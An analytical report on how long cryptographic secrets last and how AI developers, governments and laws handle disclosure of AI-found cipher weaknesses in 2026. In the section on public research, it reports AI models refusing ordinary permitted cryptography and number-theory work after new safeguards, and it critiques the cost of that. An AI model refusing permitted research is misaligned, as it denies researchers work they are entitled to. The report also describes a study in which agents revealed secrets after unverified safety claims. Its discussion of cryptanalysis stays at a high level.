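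The step that takes the most computation when adding two points is a kind of division. The usual method, Euclid's algorithm, shrinks a pair of numbers step by step while building up the answer. Schrottenloher shrinks the numbers first and stores only a record of the steps, then replays the record to build the answer, which takes less memory. He credits this idea to a paper that Google's own team had published four months before the proof, as part of work on a different quantum algorithm. In his blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the more efficient attack, admits the team knew that anyone could work out what its proofs hid by reading its previous work.

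Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Gidney counts almost exactly two months from the announcement. Gidney had found the improvement about a year before his post, so it was secret for about twelve months in total, ten of them before the announcement. The dates alone don't prove that the announcement ended the secrecy. If such secrets lasted a year on average, one that had survived ten months would have a 15% chance of ending in the next two even without an announcement. Schrottenloher's paper is better evidence, because it takes Google's result as its starting point and compares its own result with Google's.

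### Gidney's objections

Gidney had agreed to the proof as a compromise after others questioned whether publishing was wise. After the reproduction, he gave three reasons not to use the method again.

He argues first that announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. The contest that followed Google's paper supports him. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to minimize the product of qubits and Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3.0 billion. The contest's task was easier than the full attack because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. A version suited to the full attack scored about 2.0 billion, still a third below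 Google's, although the two teams' counting rules differ.

The contest worked because a program could score every design automatically, and Google's kind of proof needs such a program too. So AI agents can search by trial and error for any result that a developer can prove this way, with a published score to beat.

Second, knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

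His third objection is that the proof reveals who holds the secret, and therefore whom to threaten. He thinks it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof if quantum computers able to use the attack already existed. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

### When two months is long enough

Gidney's first two objections apply to any credible announcement, with or without a proof. Open publication doesn't avoid them, since it reveals the method immediately. These objections are better arguments for saying nothing, but silence would have left the owners of vulnerable systems with outdated estimates. Open publication does address the third objection, because nobody needs to threaten a researcher to get a method that is already published.

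His conclusion is right for this case. Google's own target for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography is 2029, and no secret with a life of a few months could last until then. The delay was also worth little to defenders. For the atomic bomb, the secrecy period and the time to build added up. But companies are already building quantum computers without the secret circuits, so the date of the first attack depends on whichever comes later:

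- earliest attack = the later of (the date the method gets out, the date a large enough machine is ready)

Two months of secrecy in 2026 could delay an attack only if the machine had been ready by then.

The answer changes when the attack needs no special machine and the fix is quick. Suppose an AI developer finds a flaw that several cloud companies can repair on their own servers in two weeks. If secrets like this lasted two months on average after an announcement, the formula from the first section gives a 79% chance that the companies would finish the repair before the secret got out. If the repair took six months, the chance would be 5%. A public proof is most useful when the companies don't take a private report seriously, because otherwise the private report is safer.

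The two-month figure comes from a single secret, which was badly protected because its central idea had already been published. Gidney doubts that the secret would have lasted long even without that clue. He may be right, because Trail of Bits mentions that another team posted a memory-saving design for the same division step only days after Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response. The contest can't show whether he is right, because its best designs built on the idea that Google had published. A fairer test would be a result whose underlying ideas had never been disclosed outside the laboratory, as may be true of some AI training methods.

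### Sealed hardware as an alternative

A zero-knowledge proof establishes only the claim that its author chose to prove. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, and discovers after paying that it is an elephant. The paper also points out, as Gidney later did, that proof that a feat is possible can help rivals achieve it.

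They propose letting the buyer inspect the whole secret in a place that the secret can't leave. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program while hiding its data even from the machine's owner. The buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into it. The seller's agent reveals everything, the buyer's agent judges what it is worth, and they bargain over a price up to a limit the buyer has set. If both accept, the buyer gets the secret and the seller gets the money. Otherwise, the program deletes the conversation.

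In the model, a seller with secure hardware discloses everything, because the buyer can no longer take the idea without paying. The two sides split the gain from the deal equally. If a method is worth $10 million with the buyer's investment and the seller could make $4 million without the buyer, the gain is $6 million and the price is $7 million.

Real chips are not perfectly secure, so the model splits the secret among chips from several suppliers, k of which would have to conspire to steal it. If each supplier has a chance p of being caught, the chance that none is caught is q = (1 − p)^k, and the hardware is safe for secrets up to a certain value:

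- largest safe value = k × penalty for each supplier × (1 − q)/q

With a penalty of $10 million and a 50% chance of being caught, one supplier can safely guard a secret worth up to $10 million, and three can guard a secret worth up to $210 million. If the secret is worth more than the limit, the seller should reveal only part of it. A hostile government could value a method of breaking a widely used cipher at far more than $210 million, and could also protect a supplier from the penalty.

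The agents may be a weak point too. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to play the seller and scored how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The models scored 0.30 on average when told they were not running in protected hardware and 0.45 when told they were. When a simulated hardware check also confirmed the protection, the average rose only to 0.47, and three models revealed less than before. A failed check cut the average to 0.09. An unsupported claim of safety therefore increased disclosure almost as much as a verified one, which a dishonest buyer could exploit. A seller can reduce this risk by having ordinary software verify the hardware before the agent receives the secret.

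Sealed hardware suits a private sale better than a public warning. It keeps the news between the two parties, but a buyer who completes the purchase learns the secret, so the seller of a dangerous method still has to choose buyers carefully. The two sides could also program the hardware to release only a verdict. A government's agent could then inspect an AI laboratory's method and report how dangerous it is without revealing the method to the government.

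### Which AI claims a program can check

Software attacks are the most promising candidates for zero-knowledge proofs, because a program can test whether an attack works. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a tool for proving that someone knows of a flaw in real software without revealing the flaw or the input that triggers it, with a view to cases where vendors ignore private reports. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar method for programs that hold cryptocurrency, in which the public sees the accounts before and after the attack but not the steps between. Proofs like these could have supported Anthropic's April 2026 claims about unpatched flaws, but they would normally have to name the vulnerable program, which would show attackers where to search. A proof that at least one of fifty listed programs has a flaw would reveal less but take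 more computation to produce.

Some claims about breaking ciphers can be checked without a zero-knowledge proof. If a laboratory says it can factor large numbers, an outsider can choose a large number, ask for its factors, and multiply them to check the answer. But this test reveals which cipher is weak, and OpenAI and Anthropic avoided naming any cipher when they announced weaknesses in deployed cryptography in December 2026.

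A developer could in principle prove that a secret model scores 60% on a fixed test, but the amount of computing makes this difficult. Google's proof covered a run of several billion processor steps, while a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 200 billion calculations for each word or part of a word it writes. Sealed hardware is more practical, because it runs the model at close to normal speed and signs the result. The test questions would have to come from someone else or stay secret until the developer had committed to a model, so that the developer could not train on them.

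Neither method can establish that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, which depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory. The methods also cannot show that a model is unable to do something. A proof that it failed 9,024 tests is little evidence of inability if the developer chose weak tests or the model could have done better with more help. Google could generate its tests at random because every input to its circuit was the same kind of problem, but nobody has a comparable way to sample all the harmful things a model might do.

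## Weaknesses in deployed cryptography found by AI, 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems at risk or explain how an attack would work. Google revealed much more about its quantum circuits, publishing exact figures for what they could do but keeping the circuits themselves secret. Intelligence agencies kept similar mathematical secrets in the 1970s, and we now know when outsiders rediscovered them.

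### How long two earlier secrets lasted

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret key beforehand. *Public-key cryptography* removes this need, because anyone can encrypt a message with a person's published key, but only that person's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret and made little use of it.

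American academics soon made the same discoveries without knowing of the British work, which GCHQ did not acknowledge until 1997. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography, along with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the RSA method, which is nearly the same as Cocks's. The general idea had stayed secret for about six years, Cocks's method for about four and Williamson's for about two.

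*Differential cryptanalysis*, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. The attacker obtains encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. IBM's cryptographers knew of the technique by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), and they built DES to resist it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, knew of it too. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret.

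Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990, about 16 years later. The secrecy preserved an American advantage in code-breaking, but it left other designers unaware of the attack. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL. Biham and Shamir could break its eight-round version with about 2,000 chosen messages, while their attack on DES needed about 140 trillion.

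These periods are upper limits, because a foreign agency may have made the same discoveries and kept them secret. They also date from a time when few people outside governments worked on cryptography, which means a small number of searching teams in the secrecy-period formula.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

GCHQ could keep its own staff quiet, but the NSA had no such control over universities. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, to warn that publishing cryptography papers could break the rules on arms exports. In April 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications under the Invention Secrecy Act. One was for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and other inventors outside academia. Davida's university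 protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months. It lifted Nicolai's later that year.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

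Voluntary review worked only if everyone with a copy cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but an outside reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### The lattice findings, published after two weeks

In late 2026 Anthropic was much more open about one of its two sets of results than the other. The results it published concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers use them to build *post-quantum cryptography*, the replacement for methods that a quantum computer could break. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has based two of its main post-quantum standards on these problems: ML-KEM, which lets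 two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

On 16 November Anthropic shared its findings privately with several outside cryptographers, and on 30 November it published them. The cryptographers released their own review the same day, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that the standards use. Its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than cryptographers had expected. For a fixed number of components, each of size n, it grows roughly as:

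- running time = n^(c × log n), where c is a constant

If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this figure from 2^64 to 2^81. If an attack's running time grew as 2^n, it would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. But the formula leaves out other factors, which are enormous here. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, well above the number needed for older attacks that are already impractical. The standards also gain security by adding components rather than increasing n, so the slower growth doesn't apply to them directly.

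Anthropic could therefore publish the method without giving anyone a usable attack. The early review let outsiders explain this on the day of publication. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards and asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack, which would let others use the failed attacks as evidence about the ciphers.

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes the speculation during those two weeks. *Nature* ran a story on 26 November speculating about a breakthrough, and a cryptic post then pointed readers to CIRG's new website, which promised a statement. People took the existence of a review group as a sign of disaster. Unlike Flyorov, who had drawn a correct conclusion from the physicists' silence, these readers were mostly wrong about the lattice results.

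### The weaknesses that stayed secret

On 2 December the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but did not name the companies or the systems. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA added that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, eight companies backed the call to migrate. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

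On 3 December, British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. NIST issued a short statement the same day, promising a faster timetable for retiring older standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

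On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery. They promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

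The table compares what the public had learned about the two sets of findings by 8 December.

| Layer | Lattice findings | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public from 30 November | Public from 2 December |
| Quality | Public, with an outside estimate of the cost of an attack | Only that there is no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards are unaffected |
| Method | Public | Withheld |
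| Artefact | No attack that anyone could run | Withheld, if one exists |

The US government learned of the undisclosed weaknesses before the public did, though neither side has said how much detail the government received. Some companies also learned something, including the internet company Cloudflare. Its head, Matthew Prince, said Cloudflare had been briefed and called it a big deal.

### What outsiders inferred from the warning

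Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect most web traffic. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the guidance's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

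Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The agency's earlier guidance had already required larger curves and long RSA keys, so the same list would have appeared with or without a new attack. Soghoian also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used curve, was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers may call a curve "broken" merely because an attack takes less work than it should. Neither company has confirmed any of this.

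Withholding the names of the affected systems makes it harder for rivals to know where to search, but it also leaves defenders unsure what to replace first. The benefit shrinks once a plausible guess is circulating, because an attacker who searches the wrong place loses some computing time, while a bank that replaces the wrong system first may be exposed for another year.

The uncertainty also affected markets. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush the migration, which could cause outages that careful planning would avoid.

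### The reported pause and the proposed rules

The companies' statement did not mention any pause in research, and reports of one came from unnamed sources. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* says Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. By his account, private talks had been going on since the summer, and the laboratories had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

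Reuters went further the same day, in a story that Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reprinted. Its two sources said that all three laboratories had paused at the NSA's request. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, summarises the details: Anthropic had been on hold since October, and Google had effectively stopped in November. The NSA was also considering three rules:

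- researchers would need a government security clearance for sensitive AI-assisted work on cryptography
- commercial users of AI would face limits on how far they could probe ciphers for flaws
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA pushed back on 8 December. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) relays the agency's explanation that it works with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies and does not seek to slow technological progress. An agency could ask for a temporary pause to protect against spying and still deny wanting to slow progress, so the denial doesn't settle what the NSA asked for.

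| Claim | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both companies confirmed it |
| The post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses | Both companies stated it |
| The laboratories could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Axios reported it |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused such research at the NSA's request | Reuters reported it; the NSA disputes that it is slowing AI |
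| The NSA may require clearances and a first look at findings | Reuters reported it as a proposal |
| The weaknesses affect P-256 or other 256-bit curves | Outsiders inferred it or heard it from unnamed sources |

On or shortly before 8 December, Anthropic publicly banned customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. Grubbs quotes the company's warning that the new safeguards may also block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. The safeguards apply even to security professionals Anthropic has vetted.

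### Publishing the methods

The people arguing about secrecy disagree on three questions: whether to publish the methods, whether the laboratories should keep looking for weaknesses, and who else may use AI to look for them. *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays opposing views on the first question reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. Schneier argued that disclosure, unlike vagueness, improves security. He expected other researchers to reproduce the results soon with unrestricted AI, and thought some might have done so already. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, accepted that there were signs others could reproduce them, but thought keeping the details private for now would give defenders time.

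Schneier's prediction is plausible, given that an outsider reproduced Google's hidden circuits within about two months of the announcement. But it supports a short delay in disclosure as much as it supports immediate disclosure. Even if others will have the method in a few months, a delay still helps any company that can finish its migration by then. Most defenders also don't need the method, because the remedy is to install an existing standard.

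Outside cryptographers need the details to check how serious the weaknesses are and whether related systems share them. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak. Independent reviewers received the lattice findings and published their own assessment. For the undisclosed weaknesses, the public can rely only on what the companies and government agencies say.

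The NSA, one of those agencies, also breaks codes. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet so it could exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. The history of differential cryptanalysis gives reasons both to trust the agency and to doubt it. DES was built to withstand the attack, so Americans who used it were safe from a technique they had never heard of. Users of other ciphers did not have this protection, and nobody warned them for 16 years.

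### Continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports withholding details while defenders assess a threat and prepare for it (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She opposes slowing the research itself, arguing that adversaries would continue to make similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, even though they had reportedly already paused.

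VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Spies stole the atomic bomb's design, and a mathematical method may fit in a much shorter document. The clearances the NSA is considering would reduce the number of people who could leak such a method. Experts cited by Wheatley say the clearances could also shut out foreign staff, in some cases from their own work.

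*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on looking for weaknesses would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, a device that would have given the government access to encrypted communications. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the project, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. Under a clearance rule, a researcher like Blaze might need official permission to use AI for such a test.

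Others prefer to let the government decide. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects it to set the rules for where and how this work is done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, agrees that the government is best placed to choose, but thinks a pause would gain between a few months and two years at most. In that time, he adds, defenders would not learn what rivals are about to find.

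A numerical example shows what a pause gains and loses. Suppose the laboratories would find the next weakness in 3 months if they kept working, and a hostile group would find it in 12. Defenders would then have nine months' warning. If the laboratories pause for six months and find it in month 9 instead, the warning shrinks to three. In return, there is nothing to steal for six more months. If there is a 20% chance that spies steal the finding as soon as it exists, the pause delays the hostile group by only 1.2 months on average:

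- average delay to attackers = chance of theft × length of the pause = 0.2 × 6 months

Attackers would lose as much time as defenders only if theft were nearly certain. The comparison is closer if the next weakness is in a system that everyone already plans to replace, because another warning about it would change little. A warning matters most for the post-quantum standards, because the world is moving to them and a flaw found in 2031 would be far more expensive than one found now. Altman made the related point that designers of new ciphers have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks may also work on old ciphers. A pause on all AI work on breaking cryptography would also stop the testing of the replacements.

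### The cost to public research

Paul Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad limits on using AI for cryptography could be a catastrophe for public research. He expects that large companies would negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers would not get, and that some academics would move abroad or join AI laboratories, where they could no longer publish freely. He has already heard from colleagues whose AI models refused ordinary research tasks that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier.

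Anthropic expects its safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. That figure has little bearing on Grubbs's concern. Hardly any of Anthropic's customers are cryptographers, so the safeguards could block a large share of cryptographers' sessions without raising the overall rate much.

Grubbs thinks the restrictions give the NSA what it has wanted at various times over the past half-century. The comparison with 1978 is partly fair. Davida's secrecy order applied to a named invention, and he knew about the order and could protest. A model's refusal affects work that never starts, and the researcher may not know what that work would have led to. But the restriction reaches less far than a law, since researchers can still work by hand or use an open-weight model. The attackers whom the safeguards are meant to stop are among those with the most reason to use an open-weight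 model.

### Whether the secret can outlast the migration

Sullivan's case for buying time depends on how long the secret lasts compared with the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish migrating by mid-2027, and Google by 2029. An executive order of June 2026 gives the US government's most important systems until the end of 2030 to replace key-agreement methods and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures (Ars Technica, *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, 2026). The previous federal deadline was 2035 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

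The secrecy period is harder to estimate. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could too, but they have not said whether they found the same ones. Even if they had found the same ones and published the dates, a single gap would be weak evidence. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, as the formula assumes, a three-month gap between two of them would be consistent with an average gap of anywhere from about three weeks to ten years.

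Forecasts give a narrower range. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries after 6 to 9 months. Mowshowitz himself expects a lag closer to 12 months. The table applies the formula to those two estimates and to two of the secrets from the 1970s, counting from 5 December 2026. Each figure is the chance that the secret is still intact on the date shown.

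| Average secrecy period | Mid-2027 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | End of 2029 (Google) | End of 2030 (federal key agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months (Carter's range) | 40% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1 year (Mowshowitz) | 57% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 years (Cocks's method) | 87% | 46% | 36% |
| 16 years (differential cryptanalysis) | 97% | 83% | 78% |

Secrets of this kind would have to last 18 years on average to have an 80% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. That is longer than differential cryptanalysis stayed secret. If AI has shortened the average to about a year, secrecy can protect almost no one except the organisations that migrate fastest.

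If rivals can't make the discovery until their models reach a certain level, the odds are better for mid-2027 and worse for 2030 than a constant rate implies. The figures also assume that an attack becomes practical as soon as the method gets out. Defenders would have longer if the attack needed a quantum computer or an enormous amount of ordinary computing, but it is unclear from the public statements whether it does.

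Migrating in time also does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. A medical record sent at the end of 2030 that must stay private for ten years would have to remain secure until the end of 2040. Even with an average of four years, the chance of that is about 3%. Digital signatures are different, because a forged signature is useful only while some system still accepts it. An organisation that cannot replace everything at once therefore has reason to start with the connections that carry its longest-lived secrets, because later upgrades cannot protect messages recorded in the meantime.

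## Laws that require AI developers to disclose, and their trade secret exceptions

Anthropic and OpenAI told the public very little about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose some of what they know about certain other dangers. All four let developers keep trade secrets from the public, and only the EU's rules routinely give a public authority the full text.

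### What each law requires

The three American laws are close copies of one another. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and puts most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and summaries of the test results when they release a model. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally.

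New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that aligned the two, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services add further reporting rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by an outside firm.

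The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies less on publication. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations, its developer must test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it send the AI Office a full report on each such model, normally by the time they release it, and publish a summary if that is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

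| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
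| What developers may cut from public documents | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Who routinely sees the full text | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | An auditor the developer pays | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

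The American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but they define an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If criminals stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer could therefore have no duty under these laws to report the theft until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights.

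### One test result under all four laws

Suppose a developer tests a new model on people with ordinary computer skills. They break into a copy of a hospital's network in 40% of attempts with the model's help and in 10% without it.

This result may fall outside all three American laws. They cover only the risk that a model will contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a person directs the attack and the model advises, the developer has no duty to publish the result unless its own framework promises that it will.

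Suppose further tests show that the model can also complete the attack alone. The danger now counts, but a test result is not an incident, so the developer doesn't have to report it within 15 days or 72 hours. What happens next depends on how it uses the model:

- If it uses the model internally and assesses the risk of doing so, the state receives a summary with the next regular report. That could be three months away, or about half the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones in cybersecurity.
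- If it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment by the day of release. Giving the model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would probably count as a release, because the laws exempt only sharing that is mainly for development, evaluation or, in Illinois, research.
- If it does neither, it doesn't have to tell anyone.

The EU code lists large-scale cyberattacks that a model makes possible among the systemic risks, so helping a human attacker is enough to qualify. The AI Office would normally learn the 40% figure, and how the developer obtained it, by the day of release.

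None of the four laws requires the developer to warn the hospital or the makers of its software, who can fix the flaws. The hospital and the software makers depend on coordinated disclosure, which is voluntary.

### Who can check a redaction

A developer that redacts a document in any of the three states must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full text for five years. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) objected that earlier versions of these laws gave nobody a procedure for contesting a redaction. The earlier New York and Illinois versions would have let officials ask for the unredacted framework, but the laws as passed do not. An attorney general might still obtain the text through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need some reason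 to suspect the redaction.

Hattingh points out that even the fact that a developer is working on a particular capability could be a trade secret. He also imagines an efficient new safety test that competitors could copy once they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and the public could not judge whether it was any good.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an independent check on redactions. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so it should cover whether each redaction was necessary. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor, can forbid it to take notes, and may redact the audit report before sending it to the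 state. Hattingh doubts that auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade secret claim.

In California, employees are the most likely check on developers. State law protects staff responsible for safety who report to the attorney general that the developer has broken the rules, and contracts cannot forbid these reports. Illinois has a similar provision, but New York's rewritten law does not.

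### Judging a secret without seeing it

Checking redactions is difficult even for an official who is willing to do it. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, argue that nobody can tell whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing and studying it. Their example is a music service with a secret algorithm that matches songs to listeners' moods. The algorithm might be a useful invention that competitors would copy, or the company might have designed it to pay some musicians less, and outsiders cannot tell which.

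This resembles Arrow's disclosure paradox, but the usual solutions don't work here. They depend on the seller and buyer both wanting a deal, so that the seller can reveal a little at a time, and on each having a reputation to protect. A company and a watchdog group want opposite things, and the group often needs the complete algorithm to find out whether it is harmful.

Charging companies for secrecy wouldn't separate good secrets from bad ones either. Suppose a developer would pay up to $2 million to keep a clever test from competitors and up to $10 million to hide an embarrassing result. A $3 million fee for each secret would lead it to disclose the test and hide the result. If the fee were high enough to make it disclose both, the developer might never run the test that produced the embarrassing result.

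More inspectors would help, but Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that governments would pay for enough of them. The American patent office has over 8,000 examiners, while the Federal Trade Commission has ten people to handle more than 1,500 requests for information a year. Working out whether one algorithm is biased could take a team of researchers weeks or months.

Buccafusco and colleagues also consider a *disclosure bond*. A group that wanted to see a secret would deposit money, and would lose it to the company if the information turned out to be harmless. This would discourage competitors from making requests just to cause trouble. But if a secret method is worth $50 million, few charities could afford a bond large enough to compensate its owner, and a small bond would cover little of the company's loss. Criminal penalties for people who publicise a harmless secret could deter those who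 can't afford to pay, but Buccafusco and colleagues call this "deeply unpalatable" because it would also frighten off journalists.

Both of these remedies put the risk on the person asking. A penalty for developers who redact without good reason would be better aimed, and the American laws arguably contain one already, since a document with unnecessary redactions doesn't comply with them. An unjustified redaction pays whenever:

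- value of hiding the information > chance of being caught × penalty

If officials checked one redaction in ten and always recognised a bad one, a $1 million fine would deter a developer only from hiding information worth less than $100,000. Deterring it from hiding a $10 million secret would take a fine of more than $100 million. The EU could impose a fine that large on a developer with turnover above about $3.3 billion. Random checks would need far fewer staff than a review of every redaction, but they would protect against the hiding of valuable secrets only if fines were much larger than those in the American laws.

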